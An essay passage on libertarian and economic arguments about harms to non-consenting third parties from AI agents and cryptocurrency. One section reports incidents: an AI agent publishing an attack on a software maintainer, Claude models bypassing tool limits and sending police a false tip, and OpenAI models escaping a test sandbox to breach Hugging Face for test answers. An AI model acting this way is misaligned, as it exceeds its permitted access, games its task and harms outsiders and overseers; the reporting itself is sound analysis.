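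Van de Poel's conditions require approval from democratically legitimate bodies, not from each person. A libertarian can object that if a million willing customers can't waive the claim of a neighbour who hasn't consented, a million voters can't either.

People who lose a vote on deploying an AI service haven't consented to its risks, but the vote can still help justify the deployment. They had a say and can campaign to reverse the decision, whereas non-users have no say when a million customers choose to use a service. The chance to reverse the decision matters only if the service can still be changed. A parliament in Lisbon also can't speak for people in Lagos who receive the AI agent's emails.

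### What AI agents have done to outsiders

Several AI agents affected people who hadn't opted in during 2026. None of these agents was as hard to stop as the translation agent.

The first case involved Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Shambaugh, a volunteer, rejected a change from an AI agent because the team had reserved that task for human contributors (PC Gamer, *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*). The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

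Only the agent's operator, who stayed anonymous, had opted in. Shambaugh had agreed to review suggestions from the public, but not to have a machine publish an article about him for rejecting one. The article harmed his reputation and took up his time, and the harm spread. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations he had never given, including one about how inaccurate content can become part of "a persistent public record". The site later admitted that AI had invented the quotations.

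The operator could have stopped the agent but left it running for six days after the article appeared, according to a follow-up post reproduced by Longterm Wiki. The operator called the project a social experiment and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. In practice, only the operator could stop the agent, and nobody else knew who the operator was.

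Libertarians disagree about whether the article infringed Shambaugh's rights. Rothbard thought that nobody owns their reputation, because it consists of other people's beliefs. On his view, a hostile article does not contradict premise 3, even if it is false. Most legal systems, however, protect people's reputations, at least against damaging falsehoods.

Anthropic's own tests affected outsiders too. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude models ran commands on other people's servers through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions on data, or used link-shortening services to evade a limit on their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

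In one case, researchers told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it sent the police a tip claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade the model to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't mention forms.

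Nobody outside Anthropic had opted in. The people at risk were detectives, the victim's family, and anyone who looked suspicious on the street named in the tip. Almost nothing happened, because the tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. Hardly anyone has a complaint if the risk is judged by that outcome. But a model that invents evidence in a murder case could waste weeks of police work or cast suspicion on an innocent person, and the police came closer to judging the risk by what could have happened. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their statement that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators".

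Anthropic could have stopped the test at any time, but it didn't tell the police about the tip of 18 July until 7 October, 81 days later. It has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring works.

We can't tell from single incidents how often agents do such things, but another test gives a rate. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, about one in five, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The rate for ordinary use should be much lower, because the testers had asked for hacking, turned on internet access and switched off the usual safeguards.

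The most serious of these incidents happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI system broke into part of its internal network over a weekend and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

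At that point, Hugging Face didn't know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models had done it during an internal test of hacking ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that connected it to the outside. They then worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke in to get them. OpenAI thinks they were "hyperfocused" on the test. They also used four accounts on other services, of which they only read two.

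Only OpenAI had opted in, but Hugging Face and the owners of the four accounts suffered an intrusion that almost any libertarian would count as a trespass. OpenAI didn't intend it, but if a rancher's cattle trample a neighbour's crops, the neighbour has a complaint even if the rancher didn't intend the damage.

OpenAI was able to stop the test and had some warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI's security team also noticed the unusual activity later. But by the time the two companies were in touch, Hugging Face had stopped the intruder on its own systems and begun to contain the damage.

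One detail of the attack on Hugging Face favours technology that no single party controls. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. Hugging Face was an outsider that had never agreed to the risk, and it recovered faster by using a model that no other company could switch off.

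The Anthropic and OpenAI incidents involved no customers, so nobody could defend them by pointing to voluntary use. They matter to premise 3 because they show a developer can infringe outsiders' rights unintentionally, even while trying to contain a model. They are poor evidence of how often a commercial translation agent would do the same, because the developers had removed safeguards in the hacking tests and people publish reports about the runs that go wrong.

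The four incidents make one version of premise 3 hard to defend. A deployer can't establish that a capable agent will respect outsiders' rights just by giving it a harmless task. Haiku 4.5 was supposed to try things out on web pages, and the agent that criticised Shambaugh was supposed to improve scientific software. The deployer needs evidence about how the agent behaves when it meets an obstacle, because Anthropic found that most of the behaviour it reported came from a model working around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

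### Who is exposed and who is responsible

The people exposed to these risks were rarely the people who could have reduced them. In Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts considered whether this is true of AI in general. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons, and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, they rated how vulnerable different groups were to 24 risks and how responsible each group was for dealing with them, on scales from 1 to 5. These are the typical median ratings:

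| Group | Vulnerability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public and others affected, who may not be users | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| Users | 4–5 | 3 at most |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3–4 | 4–5 |

Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored 4 to 5 for responsibility. Companies that supply computing power and data scored only 2 for vulnerability to most risks. One expert wrote that the people affected "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

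These figures are opinions and don't measure how much harm anyone has suffered. The study counts people as responsible partly because they are able to reduce a risk, so developers naturally score higher than bystanders. Users were rated about as vulnerable as everyone else, so the ratings don't show that people who opt in escape the harm.

It isn't necessarily unfair for some people to be exposed to a risk that others are responsible for managing. Saeri and colleagues point out that airline passengers and people who take medicines are in this position. In those industries, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give the responsible parties a reason to be careful. They think that comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing, and that a developer who slows down to be safe loses ground to competitors while everyone else gets the benefits.

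The experts' estimates also make driving look like a poor comparison. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual, and 12% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. Examples of a catastrophe include more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These estimates could easily be too high, but even a tenth of the lower one would be more than 1%.

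The experts' advice on who should act assumes that someone can. They gave developers primary responsibility largely because developers decide how a model works and can build in protections. But a stranger could download an open-weight model, give it a wallet and launch it as a translation agent. The company that trained the model couldn't recall it, the stranger might have thrown away the keys, and the 300 people who received its emails would never have had any control.

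## Whether losses that travel through markets are wrongs

Even if the translation agent never sent an unwanted email or exposed a stranger to fraud, it would still take work from human translators, who didn't opt in and could each lose far more than fifty cents. Libertarians and their critics disagree most sharply about whether this wrongs the translators.

Under a long-standing legal rule, if a new burger stand opens next to an old one and takes its customers, the owner of the old stand can't sue. Lawyers call such a loss *damnum absque injuria*, or loss without injury, where "injury" means the violation of a legal right. In *Alabama Power Co. v. Ickes* (1938), an electricity company tried to stop the American government from funding towns that wanted to run their own power systems. The company stood to lose customers, but the Supreme Court held that it had no legal right to be free of lawful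 competition. The owner of the old stand could still sue over unlawful competition, such as if the new stand falsely claimed that his kitchen had rats.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson coined the term "market harm" for such losses. In her example, which Wilkinson (2022) quotes in *Market Harms and Market Benefits*, a lacemaker has a cupboardful of lace to sell the next day when somebody invents a machine that makes lace cheaply, and her stock loses much of its value. Thomson thinks the inventor clearly hasn't infringed any of the lacemaker's rights.

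The libertarian explanation is that the lacemaker still has all her lace. She has lost other people's willingness to pay the old price, which she never owned. Rothbard's argument that nobody owns their reputation applies equally to market value. If this is right, premise 3, that the service infringes no third party's rights, would still be true even if the agent put every translator in a city out of work.

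### Why economists usually leave these losses out

Pigou left losses that travel through markets out of his calculations. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) give the full reasoning for this in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, then explain where that reasoning fails.

Suppose a translator sells 100 pages a month at $10 each, and competition lowers the price by ten cents. She stops translating two of the pages because they are no longer worth her time. On the other 98, the lower price transfers $9.80 from her to her customers. On the two she gives up, she loses less than 20 cents in total, because she was earning less than ten cents a page more than her time was worth. If the price change were half as big, the transfer would roughly halve, but the loss on abandoned pages would fall to about a quarter. So for small price changes, economists can ignore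 everything except the transfer, which cancels out because her customers gain what she loses.

A fall from $20 a page to $1 is large, but here the usual conclusion is even more favourable to the agent. Suppose a freelancer charges $20 for a page and could earn $15 doing other work in that time. The agent translates the page equally well for $1, which covers its computing costs. The customer gains $19 and the freelancer loses $5, so together they are $14 better off.

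This result depends on the freelancer finding the other work. If she can't, and the free time is worth nothing to her, she loses $20 while the customer gains $19. The $1 difference pays for computing to do work that she could have done without anyone giving up anything of value.

Wilkinson offers a useful test for distinguishing price effects from ordinary externalities. If someone takes a joyride, the people harmed by the emissions could in principle pay the driver to stay at home, and everyone would be better off. The freelancer who has other work can't make a deal like that, because she would have to pay her customer at least $19 to turn down the agent, and keeping the job is worth only $5 to her.

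But even in an ideal market, efficiency doesn't show that the losers have no complaint. Economists call an outcome efficient if nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. Endörfer (2021), in *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?*, points out that a price change moves an ideal market from one efficient outcome to another. Some people gain and others lose, so by this standard neither outcome is better. A society with prosperous translators and expensive translations could be as efficient as one with poor translators and cheap translations.

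### When price effects do real damage

Economists already knew that price effects can cause inefficiency when a market has another flaw, such as a monopoly or a distorting tax. Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that two much more common flaws have the same effect. People often lack information about what they are buying, and markets are incomplete, meaning that nobody sells some things people would pay for, such as insurance against their trade disappearing.

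Their test for inefficiency works as follows. Imagine that the government introduces a small tax and compensates every household exactly, so that each is as well off as before. If the government has money left over, it could share this out and make everyone better off, so the original situation was inefficient. Starting from no tax, the amount left over for each unit of tax is

Π − B

Here Π is the change in firms' profits and B is the extra income that households need. Both include only effects that come through something other than the prices firms and households face, such as pollution or the average quality of goods on sale. The ordinary gains and losses from price changes have already cancelled out.

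In an ideal market, Π and B are both zero. When people lack information or markets are incomplete, Π and B usually aren't both zero, and they would cancel only by coincidence. Some small tax or subsidy could therefore make everyone better off.

For example, suppose buyers can't tell careful translations from careless ones. A careful translation is worth $30 to a buyer and costs $18 to produce, while a careless one is worth $10 and costs $5. If half are careful, buyers will pay up to the average value of $20, and careful translators can stay in business. Then agents enter the market with careless translations, until three in four are careless. The average value falls to $15, which is less than a careful translation costs to produce, so the careful translators leave. Each translation they would have produced was worth $12 more to a buyer than it cost to produce.

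Greenwald and Stiglitz find that in a market like this, any small tax that raises average quality does more good than harm. This conclusion doesn't require a separate estimate of what better quality costs sellers, because they already take their own costs into account.

This gives the critic only limited support. Greenwald and Stiglitz show that a beneficial tax exists, but they set aside the politics of introducing one. They also say that information is imperfect and markets incomplete in practically all economies, so their argument applies to burger stands as well as AI agents. A critic who wants to restrict a particular service therefore has to show that the damage it does is large.

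### A fund that has to sell

The damage can be large when people have borrowed. Suppose the users of an AI investment service have borrowed to buy some asset, and the service has to sell their holdings quickly, at whatever price is available, to repay the loans. This fire sale pushes the price down by 5%.

A fund that has never used the service holds $100 of the same asset and owes $90, so its equity is $10. Its lenders cap its debt at 92% of its assets.

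- Before the fall: 90 ÷ 100 = 90%
- After the fall: 90 ÷ 95 = 94.7%

The fund can sell some of the asset and use the money to repay debt, which lowers both figures by the same amount. To get back to 92%, it has to sell an amount *x* such that

(90 − x) ÷ (95 − x) = 0.92

which gives *x* = $32.50. So a 5% fall in price has made the fund sell about a third of its holdings, and it has lost half of its own money.

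The fund's sale then pushes the price down again. The fund now holds $62.50 of the asset and owes $57.50, which is exactly at the limit. If its sale lowers the price by another 1%, it has to sell about $7.20 more. If the price falls by 5% instead, it has to sell about $36 more, and less than $2 of its original $10 remains. Any other funds with similar limits will be selling at the same time.

Part of the fund's loss is still a transfer, because whoever buys the asset cheaply will gain if the price recovers. Economists who study fire sales explain the rest in much the same way as Greenwald and Stiglitz. The fund might have been willing to pay for insurance against a sudden fall, but perhaps nobody sold any. If the fund has to stop lending to a sound business, or sell to buyers who can't use the asset as well, it causes a loss that nobody else gains from. The service's users had no reason to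 take this into account when they borrowed, because each had almost no effect on the price.

A defender of the service could reply that the fund brought this on itself by borrowing so much. If it had owed $80, its debt would have risen to only 84% of its assets, and it wouldn't have had to sell anything. Coase would ask whether the fund could have avoided the problem more cheaply than the users, and a libertarian would add that anyone who buys an asset accepts that its price may fall. These are good replies to a professional fund manager, but less convincing ones to the employees of a business that closes because the fund stopped lending to it.

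It is hard to say what right the users infringed by selling things they owned. So someone who wants to limit borrowing to prevent fire sales should probably accept premise 3 and reject premise 4, that an activity may be forbidden only if it infringes someone's rights.

### Whether a lost livelihood is a harm

Endörfer thinks that some price effects give the state the same kind of reason to act as pollution does. He compares two cases. In one, a drug company dumps toxic waste in a river, and villagers downstream suffer liver damage. In the other, Ann sells apples at a weekly market and has no other income. A company starts selling good, very cheap pears next to her, and she has to close. Most people think the state should stop the dumping but leave the pear company alone, although the villagers and Ann both suffer badly because of what somebody else did.

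The usual explanation is that stopping the pears would be inefficient. Endörfer replies that if efficiency excuses the harm to Ann, it also excuses a lot of pollution. For example, it might be efficient for the factory to clean up only nine-tenths of its waste, because cleaning up the rest would cost more than the illness it causes. The villagers who still fall ill would then have no more claim to protection than Ann.

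Mill may not have thought that market harms were an exception. Saunders (2023) argues in *J.S. Mill and Market Harms* that, for Mill, the state may in principle interfere with markets to prevent such harms, but usually does better not to. This reading fits Mill's remark that "trade is a social act".

Kogelmann and Carroll (2024), in *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities*, agree with Endörfer that if these losses are harms, there is no principled way to exempt them. But they deny that the losses are harms. If any severe loss counted as a harm, Taylor Swift would harm millions of fans by retiring, and the state would have some reason to make her keep singing. They prefer Feinberg's definition, under which you harm someone only if you set back their interests in a way that violates their rights.

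Kogelmann and Carroll then consider which of Ann's rights the pear company could have violated. If Ann had a right not to face competition, so would everyone else, and she would violate the pear company's right by selling apples. A right to a successful business would require the state to subsidise every unprofitable firm or force people to buy from it. A right to a job is more plausible, but they think the state, not the pear company, would have the duty to provide one.

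If Kogelmann and Carroll are right, Ann has no complaint against her competitor, but she may still have one against the state. They assume a normal labour market, in which she can probably find other work she would be reasonably happy with. They leave open whether there are other grounds for regulating price effects.

Hausman (1992), in *When Jack and Jill Make a Deal*, objects that natural-rights theories and welfare economics both treat side effects on other people as unusual, when they are "the rule, not the exception". He also criticises Nozick's view that a choice is voluntary as long as nobody violated any rights in limiting the options. That view assumes that every injustice violates someone's rights, which is what the two sides of this debate disagree about.

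Famine is the hardest case for anyone who thinks price effects never raise questions of justice. Hausman thinks it obvious that mass starvation raises them. Wilkinson describes how hoarding, panic buying and speculation drove up the price of rice in Bengal in 1943, until many of the poorest people couldn't afford enough to live on. About three million people died, even though Bengal had just produced its largest rice crop to date. Every individual purchase could have been voluntary, and the people who starved had no property right in anybody else's rice.

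According to Wilkinson, the lace case seems innocent because the stakes are low, the inventor gains about as much as the lacemaker loses, and the lacemaker was also trying to win customers from her competitors. None of this was true of a starving family in Bengal.

Claassen (2016), in *Externalities as a basis for regulation*, proposes that the state should decide whether a side effect is a harm by asking whether it damages someone's basic interests. His case study is the US Supreme Court's ruling on the Affordable Care Act, which required most Americans to have health insurance. Hospitals often treat uninsured people in an emergency, and other people pay part of the cost through higher insurance premiums. Claassen thinks the judges' reasoning implicitly treated externalities as a matter of basic interests.

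On this approach, starvation would count as a harm even if prices caused it, but a lacemaker's disappointing week would not. Losing one's occupation is harder to classify. Having some way to earn a living seems to be a basic interest, but it is less clear that earning it as a translator is one.

A libertarian could object that this gives the state too much discretion over which exchanges to allow. The strength of that objection depends on why free exchange matters. If it matters because markets usually make people better off, the state has good reason to intervene when they cause starvation. If it matters because people are entitled to trade what they own, restricting trade is a loss even during a famine, though most people would accept that loss to save lives.

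### Freelancers and agents that pay their own way

The case of freelancers who compete with self-sovereign agents falls somewhere between those of the lacemaker and the family in Bengal. Qu and colleagues expect agents to do well in markets for routine online work because they can run continuously and copy themselves cheaply. Customers would get their work done sooner. Qu and colleagues expect jobs that involve designing large systems or coordinating people to hold up better, at least in the near term.

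These are predictions, and the evidence from 2026 on AI and young workers' jobs in general is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026) found a larger fall in permanent hiring of young people in exposed occupations but no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada (2026) found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring.

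If agents do push down freelancers' pay, the fall may last. Kogelmann and Carroll argue that price effects are often temporary, using quinoa as an example. Its price rose from about 25 cents a pound in 2000 to about $4 as it became fashionable abroad, but new growers entered the market, and by the end of 2014 it had fallen to about 60 cents. Similarly, when a price falls, some sellers normally leave and the price recovers. But if agents can translate as many pages as anyone wants for a dollar each, the price will stay near a dollar however many human translators leave.

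Wilkinson's three conditions give mixed results. The stakes are high for someone who has spent ten years learning to translate contracts. Customers may gain more money than she loses, but a large company will hardly notice saving $19 a page, while she may be unable to pay her rent. She was also competing for customers herself, so she can't easily object to competition as such.

Endörfer rejects the argument from implicit consent, which a defender of the agent might use to say that freelancers accept the risk of competition when they enter the market. One problem with the argument is that most people have to sell their labour to live, so by Olsaretti's standard they may not have entered the market voluntarily. It is also doubtful that a translator who trained twenty years ago agreed to compete with software that costs a dollar a page.

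Some people will gain from the agents. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. They worry about machines using human labour to keep themselves running, but the people who take these jobs may be glad of the money. If price effects count against the agents when freelancers lose work, they should also count in the agents' favour when other people find work.

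Lost income is also a weak objection to *uncontrollable* services in particular, because a company that could switch off its translation model at any time would take the same customers from freelancers if it charged the same price.

Lack of control matters more if it is the reason the agent is cheap. Suppose a human translator has to pay tax and keep clients' documents confidential, while the agent does neither because nobody can make it. She then loses some customers to a seller that breaks rules she has to follow. She has a much better complaint than anyone in the burger case, where the competition is lawful.

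It also matters for compensation. In the example where the freelancer can find other work, the customer saves $19 and she loses $5. If the government took $5 from the customer and gave it to her, she would be as well off as before and the customer would still be $14 ahead. Nozick would object that the customer owes her nothing. Anyone who thinks the state should help her also faces the problem of collecting a tax from an agent that nobody controls.

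## How far cryptocurrency failures reached people who had not opted in

Terra's collapse in May 2022 wiped out savings that people had chosen to put there. Within weeks it also hurt people who had never owned TerraUSD but had savings with a company that had lent to a fund invested in Terra. How far such losses spread matters for premise 3, because a service that can ruin only its own users is much easier to defend than one that can also ruin people who never used it.

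A cryptocurrency can harm outsiders even when it works properly, for example by using so much electricity that their bills rise. It can also harm them when it fails, such as by bringing down their bank. These harms should be assessed separately, because a crash that ruins savers may well make electricity cheaper.

### From Terra to FTX

The fund was Three Arrows Capital, a hedge fund that borrowed from most of the big crypto lenders. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *A Retrospective on the Crypto Runs of 2022* (2023), which draws on bankruptcy filings, Three Arrows lost money on TerraUSD and other investments and couldn't repay its loans. It had borrowed about $2.4 billion from Genesis, $1 billion from BlockFi and nearly $680 million from Voyager.

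The lenders had raised much of this money from the public. In August 2021 they offered 7.4% to 9% interest on stablecoins, when most bank accounts paid almost nothing, and let customers withdraw at any time. But they had lent or invested the money and couldn't repay everyone at once, so they were exposed to the same kind of run as Anchor.

After Terra collapsed, customers withdrew about 20% of their funds from Celsius and 14% from Voyager in eleven days. Celsius froze withdrawals on 12 June. A second run on Voyager began the same day, and within three weeks customers had withdrawn 39% of what remained. As at Anchor, the largest investors withdrew fastest. At Celsius, accounts with more than $1 million made 35% of all withdrawals in the last days before the freeze.

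The Chicago Fed attributes Three Arrows' collapse to its investment losses, but Garcia Ocampo, Goodrich and Lovicu (2026), in *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries*, say it became insolvent because Celsius couldn't repay its own customers. Celsius had lent the fund only $75 million, so the fund's default can't explain much of Celsius's shortfall.

For a few months, FTX seemed to be rescuing other crypto firms. It invested in BlockFi, and its sister company, Alameda Research, gave Voyager a line of credit, although Voyager still went bankrupt in July. In November, FTX's customers withdrew 37% of their funds, nearly all of it in two days. Bankman-Fried said FTX had kept enough cash for 24 days of average withdrawals, but that covered 80% of what customers took out in one day. FTX went bankrupt that month, followed by BlockFi and then Genesis.

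Garcia Ocampo and colleagues treat FTX's collapse as the last in a chain of failures. The causal link to FTX is weaker than the others, because Bankman-Fried had been spending customers' money and FTX might have failed eventually even if Terra had survived.

The five companies owed money to about 4.3 million customers when they went bankrupt, counting anyone who used several of them more than once:

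| Company | Customers owed money | What they had agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 542,333 | Lending their coins for interest, after false assurances about safety |
| Voyager | 975,521 | Trading and earning interest, after Voyager misstated how far government insurance covered them |
| BlockFi | 599,766 | Lending for interest, through accounts that BlockFi hadn't registered as securities |
| Genesis | About 340,600 | Lending to Genesis, mostly through a partner company called Gemini |
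| FTX | 1,869,269 | Mainly trading and storing coins, but not lending them to its founder |

Voyager's customers had all chosen to use its services, but hardly any had agreed to lend to the hedge fund Three Arrows. Voyager's loans to the fund equaled about a fifth of what it owed its customers, and many customers were surprised to learn that the fund had put up no collateral.

Voyager's customers were users of Voyager, but most of them had no say in anything Terra did, so they were third parties to Terra. A defender of Terra could reply that Voyager chose to lend to Three Arrows, and Three Arrows chose to invest in Terra, so the customers' complaint is against Voyager. That seems right, but a deployer who sees many lenders putting other people's savings at risk in its service can't claim that everyone exposed has agreed to the risk.

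Companies now ask for much broader consent. Garcia Ocampo and colleagues read the terms of eight large crypto platforms between November 2025 and March 2026. Under most of the platforms' "earn" products, customers hand over ownership of their coins and the company may use them as it sees fit. Binance's customers agree to this "unconditionally and irrevocably". On paper, these customers have accepted the risk of another failure like that of Three Arrows, but, as with the owners of TerraUSD, it is unclear whether they understand that risk.

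Some of the losses reached people who had not agreed to the risk. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan wrote off all $95 million it had invested in FTX, and Quebec's public pension manager wrote off $150 million in Celsius. Retired teachers don't choose their fund's investments, though the Ontario loss was less than 0.05% of the fund's assets. The families of individual customers may have suffered more, since a parent who lent the family's savings to Celsius could lose money the children depended on. Gorton and Zhang (2024), in *Bank Runs During Crypto Winter*, cite letters that people wrote to the judge in the Celsius bankruptcy.

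### Trouble at the banks

Silvergate Bank and Signature Bank both served crypto companies, and the Chicago Fed says that FTX's failure put them under severe pressure. Silvergate's crypto customers withdrew about $8 billion in the last three months of 2022. To pay them, the bank sold bonds at a loss of more than $700 million. It also laid off about 200 people. In March 2023 Silvergate announced that it would close, and regulators shut Signature a few days later.

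Most of Signature Bank's deposits came from outside crypto. A landlord or law firm with an account there hadn't opted in to cryptocurrency, but could have lost whatever it held above the $250,000 insurance limit. It lost nothing because the government guaranteed every deposit. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank accounts, later charged other banks a special fee to cover the cost of such guarantees, so the loss did reach outsiders, indirectly and in small amounts.

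Crypto was only partly to blame. Rising interest rates had cut the value of bonds that many banks, including Silvergate, owned. Silicon Valley Bank, the largest to fail that month, mainly served technology start-ups and failed because of bond losses and a run by its depositors. At Silvergate, crypto customers started the run, but the bank would have lost much less by selling its bonds if interest rates had stayed low.

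Trouble then spread from a bank to a cryptocurrency when Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, disclosed that it kept $3.3 billion of the coin's roughly $40 billion reserve there. If all of that had vanished, the rest would still have covered about 92 cents per coin, but over the weekend the price of USDC fell to about 88 cents. It returned to about a dollar after the government guaranteed Silicon Valley Bank's deposits too.

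Anyone who sold $1,000 of USDC at its low in March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, lost about $120. These sellers had chosen to trust Circle, which issues USDC, but probably few had thought about where it banked. The federal guarantee of the bank's deposits protected the $3.3 billion Circle held there, at the eventual expense of banks that had never dealt with Circle.

Problems with stablecoins could also spread to the traditional financial system. According to London Business School's *Cryptogeddon*, the economist Richard Portes thinks coins like bitcoin are too marginal to bring that system down, unless traders have borrowed far more than regulators realise. He worries more about stablecoins, because they are backed by ordinary financial assets. A run on a large stablecoin could force a fire sale of those assets.

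### Why the damage stayed mostly inside crypto

Terra's investors alone lost about $40 billion in 2022, but the Chicago Fed concludes that most of that year's instability stayed within crypto. The main reason seems to be that ordinary banks had little money at stake. Garcia Ocampo and colleagues say this was still true in 2026, though large banks' exposures were growing.

A libertarian could fairly say that the system worked. Reckless companies such as Celsius went bankrupt, their customers and lenders took most of the losses, and the government didn't bail them out. The guarantees of March 2023 weaken this argument a little, but they covered bank deposits.

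Aave, Compound and Maker, which are lending programs that run as smart contracts, also kept working while the managed companies failed. A borrower might have to put up $150 of cryptocurrency to borrow $100, and if the collateral falls too far in value, the contract lets others buy it to repay the loan. Nobody at Aave could choose to lend to a well-known hedge fund without collateral. Celsius had borrowed from all three programs, and in the weeks before its bankruptcy it repaid them to get its collateral back, while its own customers couldn't withdraw anything.

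This is good evidence that a service can be safer because nobody has discretion over it. But Anchor was also an automated lender, and its program kept running while the coins it held became almost worthless. Collateral rules protect depositors only if the money they lend keeps its value. Maker had a milder version of this problem in March 2023, when its stablecoin, Dai, fell below a dollar along with USDC, which made up a large part of Dai's backing.

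### What crypto wealth does to spending and house prices

Even if no bank fails, people who lose money on cryptocurrency may spend less in shops whose owners never bought any. In *The Effects of Cryptocurrency Wealth on Household Consumption and Investment*, Aiello, Baker and colleagues (2024) measured this by following about 166,000 American households through bank and card records. They estimated each household's crypto wealth from its transfers to and from exchanges, assuming that the household bought bitcoin and Ether, the currency of Ethereum.

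Simply comparing gains with spending could mislead, because a family that plans to buy a car may sell its bitcoin first, or gamble on bitcoin to pay for the car. Aiello and colleagues therefore used the gain each household would have made if it had left its holdings from a year earlier untouched. That gain depends on what the household already owned and on market prices, not on its spending plans.

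Households spent about 9 cents more for each extra dollar of crypto wealth, roughly twice the usual estimate for gains on shares. Estimated separately, each dollar lost reduced spending by about 11 cents. Households that saved little of their income responded most strongly, at almost 14 cents per dollar. Weber, Candia and colleagues used surveys instead of bank records in *Do You Even Crypto Bro?* and also found that bitcoin's price affects how much its owners spend on durable goods.

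Aiello and colleagues estimate that crypto gains had raised American households' spending by about $30 billion at the peak in early 2021. If professional investors spent their gains as readily as households did, the total was $70 billion to $100 billion, around half a percent of what American consumers spend in a year. If a crash reversed all of that, many shops and restaurants would notice a drop in sales, but it wouldn't cause a deep recession by itself.

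The effect also reached the housing market. Bitcoin's price rose by more than 1,400% in the twelve months to late 2017, and house prices grew 0.43 percentage points faster in counties where people already owned a lot of cryptocurrency than in counties where they owned little. That is about $1,290 on a $300,000 house. Using data from other years as well, the researchers estimated that each extra dollar of crypto wealth per person raised the price of a typical house by about 15 cents over the next three months.

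A family that had never owned a bitcoin might therefore have had to pay more for its first home. But the seller received the extra money, so this is a pecuniary externality, which economists usually leave out. The effect should also work in reverse, so a crypto crash should help some first-time buyers. The lost sales after a crash are harder to dismiss, especially if a shop lays off staff who can't quickly find other jobs.

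These estimates rest on guesses about what people owned, because the households' transfers show that money went to an exchange but not what it bought there. The spending results also leave out 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic kept people at home. The median portfolio was only $464, so the typical owner who lost everything would have cut spending by about $50.

### Electricity bills in towns with miners

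The clearest harm to outsiders came from Bitcoin working as intended. Bitcoin has no manager to decide which payments are valid. Instead, it rewards people for running computers that race to solve puzzles, and the winner adds the next entries to the ledger. This process, called mining, uses a great deal of electricity.

*When cryptomining comes to town* (Benetton, Compiani and Morse, 2023) studies the effect of cryptomining on upstate New York, where cold weather and cheap hydropower had attracted miners. When demand for electricity rises there, the grid buys from more expensive power stations and passes the higher price on to households and small businesses. Because electricity prices rise for many other reasons, the study looks at how they moved with the price of bitcoin. A higher bitcoin price makes mining more profitable but shouldn't directly change how much electricity a family uses.

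Cryptocurrency mining cost the region's households an estimated $204 million a year and its small businesses $92 million. The average household paid an extra $88 for electricity, and the average small business $168. Households could do little to avoid this. When electricity cost 10% more, they used only about 0.7% less of it. Local governments collected nearly $40 million more in revenue, which offset about 14% of the losses.

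The estimate attributes to mining any change in electricity prices that tracked bitcoin's price. Another factor could have moved with both, although the results held up when the researchers adjusted for the weather and looked at changes from one period to the next. Ripple, a company whose cryptocurrency doesn't need mining, helped fund two of the three researchers.

Much of the households' loss went to electricity producers, because people who used the same amount of electricity as before paid more for it. Benetton and colleagues put the producers' extra profit at $62 million or more. An economist who follows Pigou would exclude this transfer and count only the rest of the loss, plus the pollution from generating the extra power, which the study doesn't value in dollars. Households still had to pay the higher bills, though, and in Plattsburgh miners added nearly $10 to monthly bills in January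 2018.

In China, provincial governments fixed electricity prices, so the extra demand from mining could lead to shortages instead of higher bills. Benetton and colleagues compared inland cities that had miners with similar ones that didn't. After miners arrived, investment in buildings and equipment fell by 19% a year and wages by 10%. If mining caused this, power companies' gains did not match the losses to businesses and workers. But the effects are surprisingly large for warehouses full of computers, and miners may have chosen cities that were already struggling in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

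Using bitcoin was voluntary in these towns, but residents paid higher bills because of it whether or not they used it. Their losses were largest when bitcoin's price was high, so a collapse in the price would have lowered their bills while hurting bitcoin's owners.

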